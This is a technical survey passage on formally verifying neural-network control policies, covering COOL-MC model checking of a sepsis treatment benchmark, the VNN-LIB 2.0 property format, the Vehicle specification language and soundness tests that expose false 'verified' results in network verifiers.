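Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, connect Storm to software for reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error. The user describes the MDP in a language called PRISM. The three-state example could look like this:

```
mdp

module patient
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = critical, 1 = survived, 2 = died

  [mild]   s=0 -> 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.6:(s'=0);
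  [strong] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [done]   s>0 -> 1.0:(s'=s);
endmodule

label "survived" = s=1;
label "died" = s=2;
```

Each command names an action, the states in which it is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities. COOL-MC uses this file and the trained policy to build the chain:

1. It starts at the initial state.
2. Through a callback function, it passes the state to the policy, which returns an action.
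3. It looks up where this action can lead and adds those states and probabilities to the chain.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every new state, but stops wherever the property is already decided.

Storm then computes the probability on the finished chain.

COOL-MC only runs the network, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter. However, states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must choose each action from the current state alone. Users can add past events to the state, but this increases the number of states.

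If a network chooses an action that the model does not allow in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order instead. The computed probability therefore describes the network combined with this rule, and a deployed system that handles such cases differently could do better or worse.

COOL-MC is a Python program with separate components for training and verification. Users can train a policy on the PRISM model or in an environment written for OpenAI Gym, a common interface for reinforcement learning. COOL-MC does not require a formal relation between the environment and the model, so users have to make sure they match. The computed probability always refers to the PRISM model.

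Properties often refer to labels, and COOL-MC can add labels while it builds the chain. For example, it can label every state in which a measurement exceeds a threshold. It can also label each state with the action the policy takes there, so a user can ask how likely the policy is to ever give the maximum dose.

Another option changes what the policy observes but not the plant. In *COOL-MC*, a case study of bridge maintenance, Gross (2026) checks a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. A bridge fails with probability 0.036. If the policy always observes that the period is in its last four years, the probability rises to 0.075. This suggests that the policy does less maintenance when it observes that the period is close to ending. The model's deterioration rates are artificial, so these figures don't measure the risk to actual bridges.

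### Policies that choose at random

Some training methods produce policies that assign a probability to each action and draw one at random. Suppose a policy chooses each of the two treatments in the three-state example with probability 0.5. The patient then survives the next step with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 and remains critical with probability 0.4. The equation becomes p = 0.4 + 0.4p, so p is about 0.67.

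In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) build the whole chain by weighting each transition with the probability that the policy picks the action. The original version of COOL-MC simplified this by assuming that the policy always picks its most likely action.

The shortcut can be badly wrong. In a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, it gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1. This is probably because the property had no time limit, so even a policy that makes a fatal move only once in a thousand steps is certain to collide eventually. The full calculation needed 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. In two other games, both methods gave the same probabilities.

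### The sepsis study

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Gross studies treatment policies on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 patients in the MIMIC-III database. The records cover intensive care from 2001 to 2012.

The model has 717 states. One is an artificial starting state, which leads to each clinical state with a probability that matches how often patients arrived in that condition. A probability computed from this state is therefore an average over all incoming patients. Each clinical state stands for a cluster of similar conditions and has 47 features, such as age, vital signs and blood values. At each step, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluids and one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so there are 25 possible actions. Survival means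 the patient is alive after 90 days.

The PRISM file contains only a number for each state, because a file with all 47 features would take up several gigabytes and model checkers run out of memory while loading it. COOL-MC looks up a state's features whenever it queries the policy or assigns a label. For example, it labels a state "high SOFA" if its SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter.

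Gross first had Storm compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever reaching high SOFA | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| High SOFA and high lactate together at some point | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| High SOFA at some point | 0.4428 | – |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | – |
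| High SOFA and low blood pressure together at some point | 0.1865 | – |
| Death without ever reaching high SOFA | 0.0504 | – |
| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | – |

Each figure may come from a different policy, so a single policy may not achieve several of them. Fewer deaths without high SOFA would not necessarily mean fewer deaths overall, because a policy could let patients' organs fail before they die. The share of deaths that no policy can prevent in this model is 1 - 0.8751, or about 12.5 percent.

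Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons, first to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and then on 25,000 simulated patients. During the second stage, a safety mechanism called a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Under the finished policy, the probability that a patient survives is 0.8751, the highest possible.

This result is not surprising after such training, and Storm had already found an optimal policy without a network. Gross trained one because it takes patient features as input instead of state numbers, so it might also work for conditions outside the model, though the verification does not cover them.

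The other queries show how the policy reaches this result:

- With probability 0.2159, a patient survives without receiving either treatment at any step.
- With probability 0.5414, a patient receives the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point.
- With probability 0.1029, a patient receives the maximum dose of both at some point.

The policy also chooses no treatment in 32.4 percent of the states. Patients pass through some states much more often than others, so this is not a share of patients.

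To find out which features the policy relies on, Gross removed one input at a time and recomputed the survival probability. The probability fell most when he removed the fluid dose from the previous four hours. In a second test, he shuffled the values of one feature across states, and the same input was the most important in 93.4 percent of the states. Gross concludes that the policy may mostly adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This is plausible, but removing an input also gives the network combinations of values that did not occur in training, which may explain part of the drop.

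None of these figures is a real patient's chance of survival. Clustering discards many differences between patients, and treatment may have changed since 2012. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

The transition probabilities also have problems that Storm's calculation cannot correct. The model has 112,821 transitions, so many of the estimates probably rest on few cases. An optimal policy tends to favour treatments that looked good by luck, so 0.8751 is probably too high. Doctors also tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, so the records don't directly show how a patient would have done on a different treatment.

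### State explosion

The number of possible states multiplies with each variable added to a model, a problem researchers call state explosion. One example is *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a case study of a blood bank that orders platelets. Platelets last about five days, so the model records the stock of each age from one to five days, in units from 0 to 30. It also records the pending order, the day of the week and one of two phases of the day. These variables allow 7 × 2 × 31⁶ combinations, or about 12 billion. Most of them never occur, but the full MDP still has 1,684,220 states.

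COOL-MC can avoid much of it because it builds only the states that the policy can reach:

| Model | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, policy's chain | Transitions, policy's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
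| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 |

The reduction in states varies widely. The platelet chain has 0.3 percent of the full model's states, probably because the policy keeps the stock within a narrow range. In the collision-avoidance model, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on 100 cells. The three objects have 100³ = 1,000,000 possible arrangements, and the chain has the same number of states. The policy controls only the agent, so it can do little to limit where the obstacles go.

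Gross and colleagues ran the collision test on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the Markov chain induced by the policy. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took four. On the 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large. A 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million arrangements.

The size of the chain also depends on the property. COOL-MC built 27,856 states to compute the probability that a bridge fails, but only 5,174 for the probability that a bridge falls into poor condition, because it could stop at any state where a bridge was in poor condition.

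A chain describes only one policy, so it doesn't show whether a better one exists. In the platelet model, the trained policy runs out of stock within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 0.029. Gross checked the full MDP and found that the best possible policy has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost 100 million times lower. Another query gave a probability of 0.015 that, under the trained policy, stock runs out without first falling below five units, so about half of the shortages would come without that warning.

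### Sampling when exact analysis is too slow

Sampling can still estimate a probability when a model is too large for Storm. In the three-state example, 1,000 simulated patients on the mild treatment would give an estimate within about 0.03 of the true 0.75 in 95 percent of repetitions.

NNV3, the version of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues published in September 2026, has a sampling mode for networks that are too large for its set-based analysis. It relies on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample to predict the range of future values. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the procedure:

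1. Train a small network, the surrogate, to imitate the original on sampled inputs.
2. Compute the surrogate's reachable set, here the set of its possible outputs, with the usual guaranteed methods.
3. Draw new inputs, called the calibration set, and measure the surrogate's error on each.
4. Pick one of the largest errors as a limit and widen the surrogate's set by that amount.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new input, drawn from the same distribution, produces an output inside the widened set. By chance, a calibration set may contain too few large errors, so that the widened set has less than the stated coverage. Confidence is the probability of drawing a calibration set that achieves the stated coverage.

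Suppose the limit is the largest error in the calibration set and the promised coverage is 99.9 percent. The limit is too low only if none of the calibration inputs are among the 0.1 percent of inputs with the largest errors. With m inputs, this happens with probability 0.999ᵐ. For 99.9 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.001, which requires 6,905 inputs. Using the second-largest error as the limit requires 9,230.

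Tumlin and colleagues tested three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They used 9,230 calibration inputs per property to reach 99.9 percent for both coverage and confidence. NNV3 verified each property in about two minutes.

"Verified" is a weaker claim here than elsewhere in NNV. Tumlin and colleagues point out that the widened set is not an over-approximation and may leave out some outputs. With 99.9 percent coverage, up to one input in a thousand could violate the property. If the starting states of the small example loop were drawn evenly from [-1, 1], the property could fail on intervals with a total length of 0.002. These could include a fault on an interval one millionth wide, which an attacker could search for. The coverage also applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, so it may not hold for the inputs a deployed network receives.

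These coverage and confidence percentages are not comparable to the sepsis policy's 0.8751, which is the probability that a patient in the model survives. The randomness in that probability comes from the patient's condition on arrival and the course of the disease. For coverage it comes from the choice of input, and for confidence from the choice of calibration set. A coverage of 99.9 percent does not mean that a controller works 99.9 percent of the time, because its outputs may stay inside the widened set and still steer the plant badly.

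The sampling mode's main advantage is its speed on large networks. Its running time depends mostly on how long the network takes to process an input, not on how many ReLUs are undecided. Users can combine it with NNV's guaranteed methods in a longer analysis, but even one sampling step makes the final verdict probabilistic.

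## VNN-LIB 2.0: a common language for properties

The tools described so far take their problems in different forms. Marabou takes Python calls, α,β-CROWN takes PyTorch modules, JuliaReach takes Julia code and COOL-MC takes PRISM files. Anyone who wants a second tool to confirm a result has to restate the problem, and may accidentally change it. For properties of a network alone, without a plant, researchers have largely solved this with a pair of file formats.

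An ONNX file holds the network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, together with the trained weights. A VNN-LIB file lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Given both files, a verifier checks whether any input satisfies all the conditions. Because the conditions describe a violation of the property, "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

### The competition behind the formats

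The two formats became standard through VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, which began in 2020 and has required both since 2021. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. In 2026 there were 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Benchmarks that at least half the teams vote for form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track.

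The organizers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three types, which all cost the same:

- 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor
- 32 virtual processors and a newer graphics processor (A10G)
- 8 virtual processors and an older one (V100)

In 2026 every team that wanted a graphics processor picked the newer one.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake. "Unknown" and timeouts earn nothing, and speed earns no bonus. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. On cersyve, for example, the tools that solved all 12 problems got 100, and CORA, which solved 11, got 91.7. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total was 2,400, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.

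Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. If the best tool solves every problem, each cersyve problem is worth 8.3 points, while each problem in a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 problems is worth about 0.09. The overall ranking therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks people propose.

### What was wrong with version 1.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a paper on its theory, followed in May 2026. The paper criticizes version 1.0 for having no formal syntax, little expressive power, no types and no semantics.

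**Syntax.** Version 1.0 had no written grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and accepted a slightly different language. Even descriptions of that version disagree. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic as version 2.0. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. The grammar is stricter than people are used to, and an example in the paper by Roy and colleagues breaks it by naming a network `f-copy`, although names may contain only letters, digits and underscores.

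VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a property to refer to several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and to set conditions on hidden layers. A version 1.0 file could refer to only one network, with one input tensor (an array of numbers) and one output tensor. People who needed two networks merged them into one ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. The verifier also could no longer detect that two parts of the merged file were copies and share bounds between them. Some users also had to move parts of the property into the network. For example, the LinearizeNN benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so its networks include an extra connection that copies the input into the output.

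**Types.** A version 1.0 file did not record whether the user meant exact real numbers or the floating-point numbers of a deployed network. Version 2.0 requires a number type for every tensor. The type `float32` specifies single-precision arithmetic. With the type `real`, the user explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. This makes the assumption visible but does not extend the proof to the deployed network. The type checker also rejects any comparison between numbers of different types.

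**Semantics.** Version 2.0 defines exactly which mathematical problem each well-formed query represents. Version 1.0 had no such definition, so nobody could prove that a verifier solves the problem a query represents, or that a program that simplifies queries preserves their meaning.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a one-line statement about small changes to an image takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own limits. Version 2.0 still requires users to refer to each number in a tensor separately.

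### The network theory

A query's meaning depends on what the network computes, which ONNX does not define precisely. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, as something that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". ONNX also keeps changing, and its developers may add new number types or operations.

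Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of what any model format has to supply:

- the number types and the values each one contains
- the arithmetic and comparisons on those numbers
- what counts as a model, and the types and shapes of its inputs and outputs
- a way to refer to intermediate results
- a test of whether two models have the same structure
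- the function that each model computes

Each ONNX version fills in this list in its own way, so a new ONNX version doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file, since the query file doesn't specify one. It should stop with an error if two networks in a query use different versions.

This separates the two standards cleanly, but ONNX still lacks a formal definition. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but the semantics still had no release date in 2026. For example, ONNX does not specify the order of additions, which can affect the result because of rounding. A `float32` query therefore has no exact meaning until someone specifies such details.

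Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a programming language and proof checker. This helps rule out contradictions between the grammar, the types and the semantics. The Agda version doesn't show that any existing verifier follows the standard, but a proof of that could build on its definitions.

### A query for the small example loop

Suppose an ONNX file contains the policy u = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), and the property is that the next state, x + 0.5u, stays within [-0.5, 0.5] for every x in [-1, 1]. The query is:

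```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (> (+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0])) 0.5)
            (< (+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0])) -0.5)))
```

A complete file starts with one more line, which gives the VNN-LIB version.

The first line introduces a network called `policy`. When starting the run, the user tells the verifier which ONNX file this name refers to. The next two lines declare an input tensor `X` and an output tensor `U`. Each holds a single real number, as `[1]` indicates. Positions count from zero, so `X[0]` is the state x and `U[0]` is the action u.

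Each `assert` adds a condition that a counterexample must meet. Operators come before the numbers they apply to, so `(+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0]))` means x + 0.5u. The first two conditions keep x in [-1, 1]. The third requires the next state to be above 0.5 or below -0.5. Because the next state is always 0.5x, no x meets all three conditions, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable".

Users have to negate the property themselves, and mistakes can be hard to notice. If the last condition used `and` instead of `or`, the next state would have to be above 0.5 and below -0.5 at once. The verifier would then correctly return "unsatisfiable" for every policy, including dangerous ones.

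### Two steps with two copies

Like Marabou's Python interface, version 2.0 can link copies of a policy to state properties of several steps. In the small example loop, the state after two steps is 0.25x, so it should lie within [-0.25, 0.25]. The query uses the policy twice:

```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

(declare-network policy2
  (equal-to policy)
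  (declare-input  Z real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== Z[0] (+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0]))))
(assert (or (> (+ Z[0] (* 0.5 W[0])) 0.25)
            (< (+ Z[0] (* 0.5 W[0])) -0.25)))
```

The line `(equal-to policy)` specifies that both networks use the same ONNX file, so the verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other. The condition with `==` links the two steps by making the second copy's input equal to the state after the first step. Without it, the verifier could pick Z = 1, which leads to a state of 0.5, and return a counterexample that the loop can never produce. A third step would need a third copy, which would also have to refer to `policy`, because `equal-to` may not refer to a network that is declared as a copy.

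Two copies can also express monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers an output. A counterexample is a pair of inputs where the larger input gives the smaller output. The related keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a policy before and after retraining.

As with Marabou, this approach suits short horizons. A single query for all 50 control steps of the cruise-control benchmark would contain 5,000 neurons. It would also have to describe the plant using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the only arithmetic operations VNN-LIB offers.

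### Adoption in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 included both version 2.0 and version 1.0 files, and tools fell back on the version 1.0 files whenever they could not handle something in the new ones. The regular track therefore shows that teams were willing to convert their benchmarks, but provides little evidence of how well tools support the new features.

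Four benchmarks in the extended track are a better test, because they exist only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, but judging by their names, they cover monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, nonlinear conditions for cruise control, and a network with several kinds of input. Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking. α,β-CROWN led with 600 points, followed by Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478, and the other three had fewer than 300. A score of 600 means that no other tool did better on any of the track's six benchmarks, but not that α,β-CROWN solved every problem.

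The organizers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027. They also plan to adopt its standard command-line interface, through which other programs can start a verifier and check which features it supports.

### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Engineers think about a policy in metres and seconds, but most networks receive rescaled numbers without units. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) calls the difficulty of connecting proofs about these two levels the embedding gap. The paper's tool, also called Vehicle, has a language for stating a property in the problem's own terms and describing how the program rescales the inputs. A compiler then produces the queries for the verifier.

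Their example is a car on a straight road that is 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing from the side. The policy receives the current sensor reading s and the previous one r, both in metres from the middle of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The property in Vehicle is:

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s - r| < 1.25.

The network receives a = (s + 4)/8 and b = (r + 4)/8 instead of s and r. Substituting s = 8a - 4 and r = 8b - 4 gives the property that a network verifier has to check:

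if a and b lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < c + 16a - 8b < 5.25.

An expert on cars could review the first version but would have trouble with the second. If someone made a mistake converting one to the other by hand, the verifier might prove the wrong statement.

The compiler performs this substitution automatically. It replaces whole tensors at once where it can, because solving for each number separately would be too slow for large inputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) reports that compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, over a range from 100 to 6,000. The compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties, written in real-world units, into 42 queries in about half a second.

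Vehicle cannot handle properties that nest "for every" and "there is", such as the control barrier function condition that for every safe state there is a suitable action. VNN-LIB can only express whether some input exists, so such properties have no direct translation. The compiler must also be able to undo the rescaling, which is easy for linear formulas like those in the car example but may be impossible for more complicated ones.

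Some gaps are harder to close, such as when a yes-or-no input enters the network as 0 or 1. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, people usually let the verifier check every number in between, because listing the allowed values separately makes verification much slower. The verifier may then return a counterexample with an input of 0.97, which can never occur. According to the same paper, CAISAR, another high-level language, works with many more verifiers than Vehicle but does not address the embedding gap.

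### From the policy to the road

In the car example, the goal is for the car never to leave the road. This is a property of the closed loop, but Vehicle describes only networks. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that users can export a verified property to an interactive theorem prover such as Agda and finish the proof there.

The proof in the car example is short enough to follow by hand. In each time step, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. From one step to the next, this change differs only by the policy's correction c and the shift in wind speed d. If the car was at q one step ago and is at p now, its next position is therefore

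p + (p - q) + c + d = 2p - q + c + d.

The sensor readings are s = p + e and r = q + e′, where e and e′ are the sensor's errors. The next position is then

(c + 2s - r) - 2e + e′ + d.

The verified property keeps the absolute value of the bracketed expression below 1.25. In the model, the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 and the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the middle, so it is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is at most 3.25, so the property applies again, and the same argument covers every later step.

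This proof covers all future time without computing reachable sets, using the same approach as the work on airborne collision avoidance that *Vancomycert* describes. However, people had to find a suitable property, and the method works only if the policy has it.

### Closed-loop problems have no common format

VNN-LIB cannot express differential equations, a control period or a condition that must hold at every moment. COOL-MC's PRISM files describe the plant, but only for finite models. The benchmarks in the ARCH competition for closed-loop tools are available as files on GitHub, and the competition report explains them in text and formulas. Each team translates them into its own tool's language.

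A team that overlooked how a benchmark converts the network's output into an action would analyze a different control loop from the one intended. In the TORA benchmark, one of the three policies acts once a second, and users have to subtract 10 from the network's output to get the action. The other two act every half second, and users have to multiply the output by 11. In the unicycle benchmark, users have to subtract 20.

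The text can also contain errors. In the report by Sasaki and colleagues, some of the VerticalCAS advisories are instructions for the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound. The unit is almost certainly feet per minute, since 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, close to the speeds at which the aircraft starts. The attitude-control benchmark also contains an error, in the line that may have led immrax's developers to report the opposite verdict.

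A common format would need to cover at least the plant's equations, the control period, the processing before and after the network, the starting states, the disturbances, and the times at which each condition must hold. Akinwande and colleagues' definition of a closed-loop problem includes most of these, but it is mathematical and does not specify a file format. Roy and colleagues mention proposals to extend VNN-LIB with network derivatives and a standard format for proof records. Derivatives would make it easier to state Lyapunov conditions for continuous motion, but users would still have no standard way to describe the plant.

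## When "verified" is wrong: testing the verifiers

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou have all returned "verified" for properties that were false. Verifiers are large programs, and a coding mistake can make them compute a range that is too narrow. If a faulty tool put the next state of the small example loop in [-0.4, 0.4], it would "prove" that the next state always stays below 0.45, although x = 1 leads to 0.5. Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can have the same effect. Even a verifier without such faults can mislead its users, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and deployed networks round.

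### Why ordinary benchmarks miss false proofs

Most benchmark problems have no known answer. In the yearly competition for network verifiers, a "verified" result counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. This works poorly on hard problems, which may have counterexamples that no tool can find.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 competition. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou returned "verified" on every problem in it, and no entrant found a counterexample that would have contradicted those results. The proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

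The 2026 results on the vision transformer benchmark look similar. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "verified" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Again no tool found a counterexample. ACT came tenth overall, and the organizers penalized ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be genuine, but the organizers have no way to tell. Because each benchmark is scored relative to the best tool, α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points to ACT here, its largest loss in the regular track.

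### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by training networks with deliberate faults, so that they know some properties are false. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

Each problem starts with a random input of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and one of two labels. The property to verify is that the network gives that label to every input in a box around this one, where each number may change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. For ten such boxes per network, the team picks a random point near a corner of the box and trains the network to give the wrong label there.

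The training has two conflicting goals:

- **The chosen point must fail.** The training pushes the wrong label's score up only until it leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
- **The rest of the box should pass.** In every round, the program searches for other inputs with the wrong label and trains the network to correct them. Each correction tends to undo earlier ones, so the program also keeps training on the inputs from up to 300 recent rounds.

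The team then attacked every box with a gradient search that used 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with a second collection of attacks. They kept only the 206 of 260 counterexamples in boxes where these attacks found nothing. On two networks, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled input was less than 0.001. Each network also has ten boxes without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

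Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on ReLU phases and once splitting the input box. The table shows how many of the hidden counterexamples each tool wrongly "verified" as absent.

| Tool | Type of network | False "verified" results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on phases | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
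| NeuralSAT, splitting on phases | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | all types it supports | none |
| PyRAT | all types it supports | none |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, which the two tools use to compute bounds. The bug involved average-pooling layers, which slide a window over their input and output the mean of the numbers in the window. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without any warning, on networks where the window moves by a different distance. Its developers fixed the bug with the help of the test cases, and both tools have adopted the fix.

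Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence if they share a library. CROWN-Reach and SuperSimple also use auto_LiRPA, so a new bug in that library could affect all four tools.

The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect its connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems. The 2024 version made no errors on the tanh networks, but it does not support vision transformers, so the test could not show whether that problem persists.

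A clean result on this benchmark does not show that a tool is sound, and a tool that proves fewer properties has fewer chances to make a mistake. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25 percent of the properties without a planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved 45 or 35 percent, depending on how it split.

The 2026 competition included a newer version of SoundnessBench, with two networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for 45 of the problems, and Vibecheck found them for 39. The counterexamples were not well hidden from the strongest tools, and a tool that finds one stops before it could produce a false proof.

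Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers for both true and false properties. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and translated them into ReLU networks using a construction based on Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and the University of Kent's Bright verifier answered all 100 problems correctly.

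### When the order of addition matters

Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ only every second whole number is available. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two of them and rounds to 2⁵³. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(2⁵³ + 1) - 2⁵³ = 0
(2⁵³ - 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Every neuron adds up many numbers, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the network processes at once.

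Careful verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which is called outward rounding. In the first order above, the tool would enclose 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and get [0, 2] after the subtraction, which contains both possible results. In the second order, nothing needs rounding, so the tool gets [1, 1]. If the tool uses the second order but the deployed network uses the first, the network's result of 0 lies outside the range that was supposed to contain it.

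Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed rounding mode if the hardware may add in any order. Linear bounds and zonotopes do not help, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. A tool would be safe if it computed the lower limit in the order that gives the smallest result and the upper limit in the order that gives the largest. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the right order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

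For most networks, the differences are tiny. Rounding a number near 1 to single precision changes it by at most 0.00000006, which is unlikely to affect a small policy that satisfies its property with a margin of 0.1. But people can deliberately build networks that pass verification and misbehave on certain hardware or software. All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed some of these networks. A large margin is therefore reassuring only if the network comes from a trusted source.

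### How the competition checks counterexamples

In 2025 the competition's organizers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. In a message to the participants, Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, explained that the organizers would therefore publish two sets of results. The first accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly when the organizers rerun it. The second allows a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues list the following numbers of wrong answers, which include missing counterexamples:

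| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The additional errors are all "verified" answers that count as correct without the tolerance. The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, so valid counterexamples contradict more "verified" answers. The only change in the final ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

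A tolerance can also make a true property look false. In the small example loop, the next state never exceeds 0.5 if x is in [-1, 1]. But if the organizers accepted inputs up to 1.000001, x = 1.000001 would lead to 0.5000005 and count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property and another could refute it, both within the rules.

The 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, therefore require the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. The organizers run the network on this input with fixed versions of the software, on an ordinary processor, and then compare the output with the property:

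- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid. Tools that returned "verified" lose 150 points.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but other tools lose nothing.
- Otherwise, the tool that submitted the counterexample loses 150 points.

In the second case, two tools can give opposite answers and both get full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed software makes the decision reproducible, but its output is also rounded, so other software could lead to a different decision on a borderline case.

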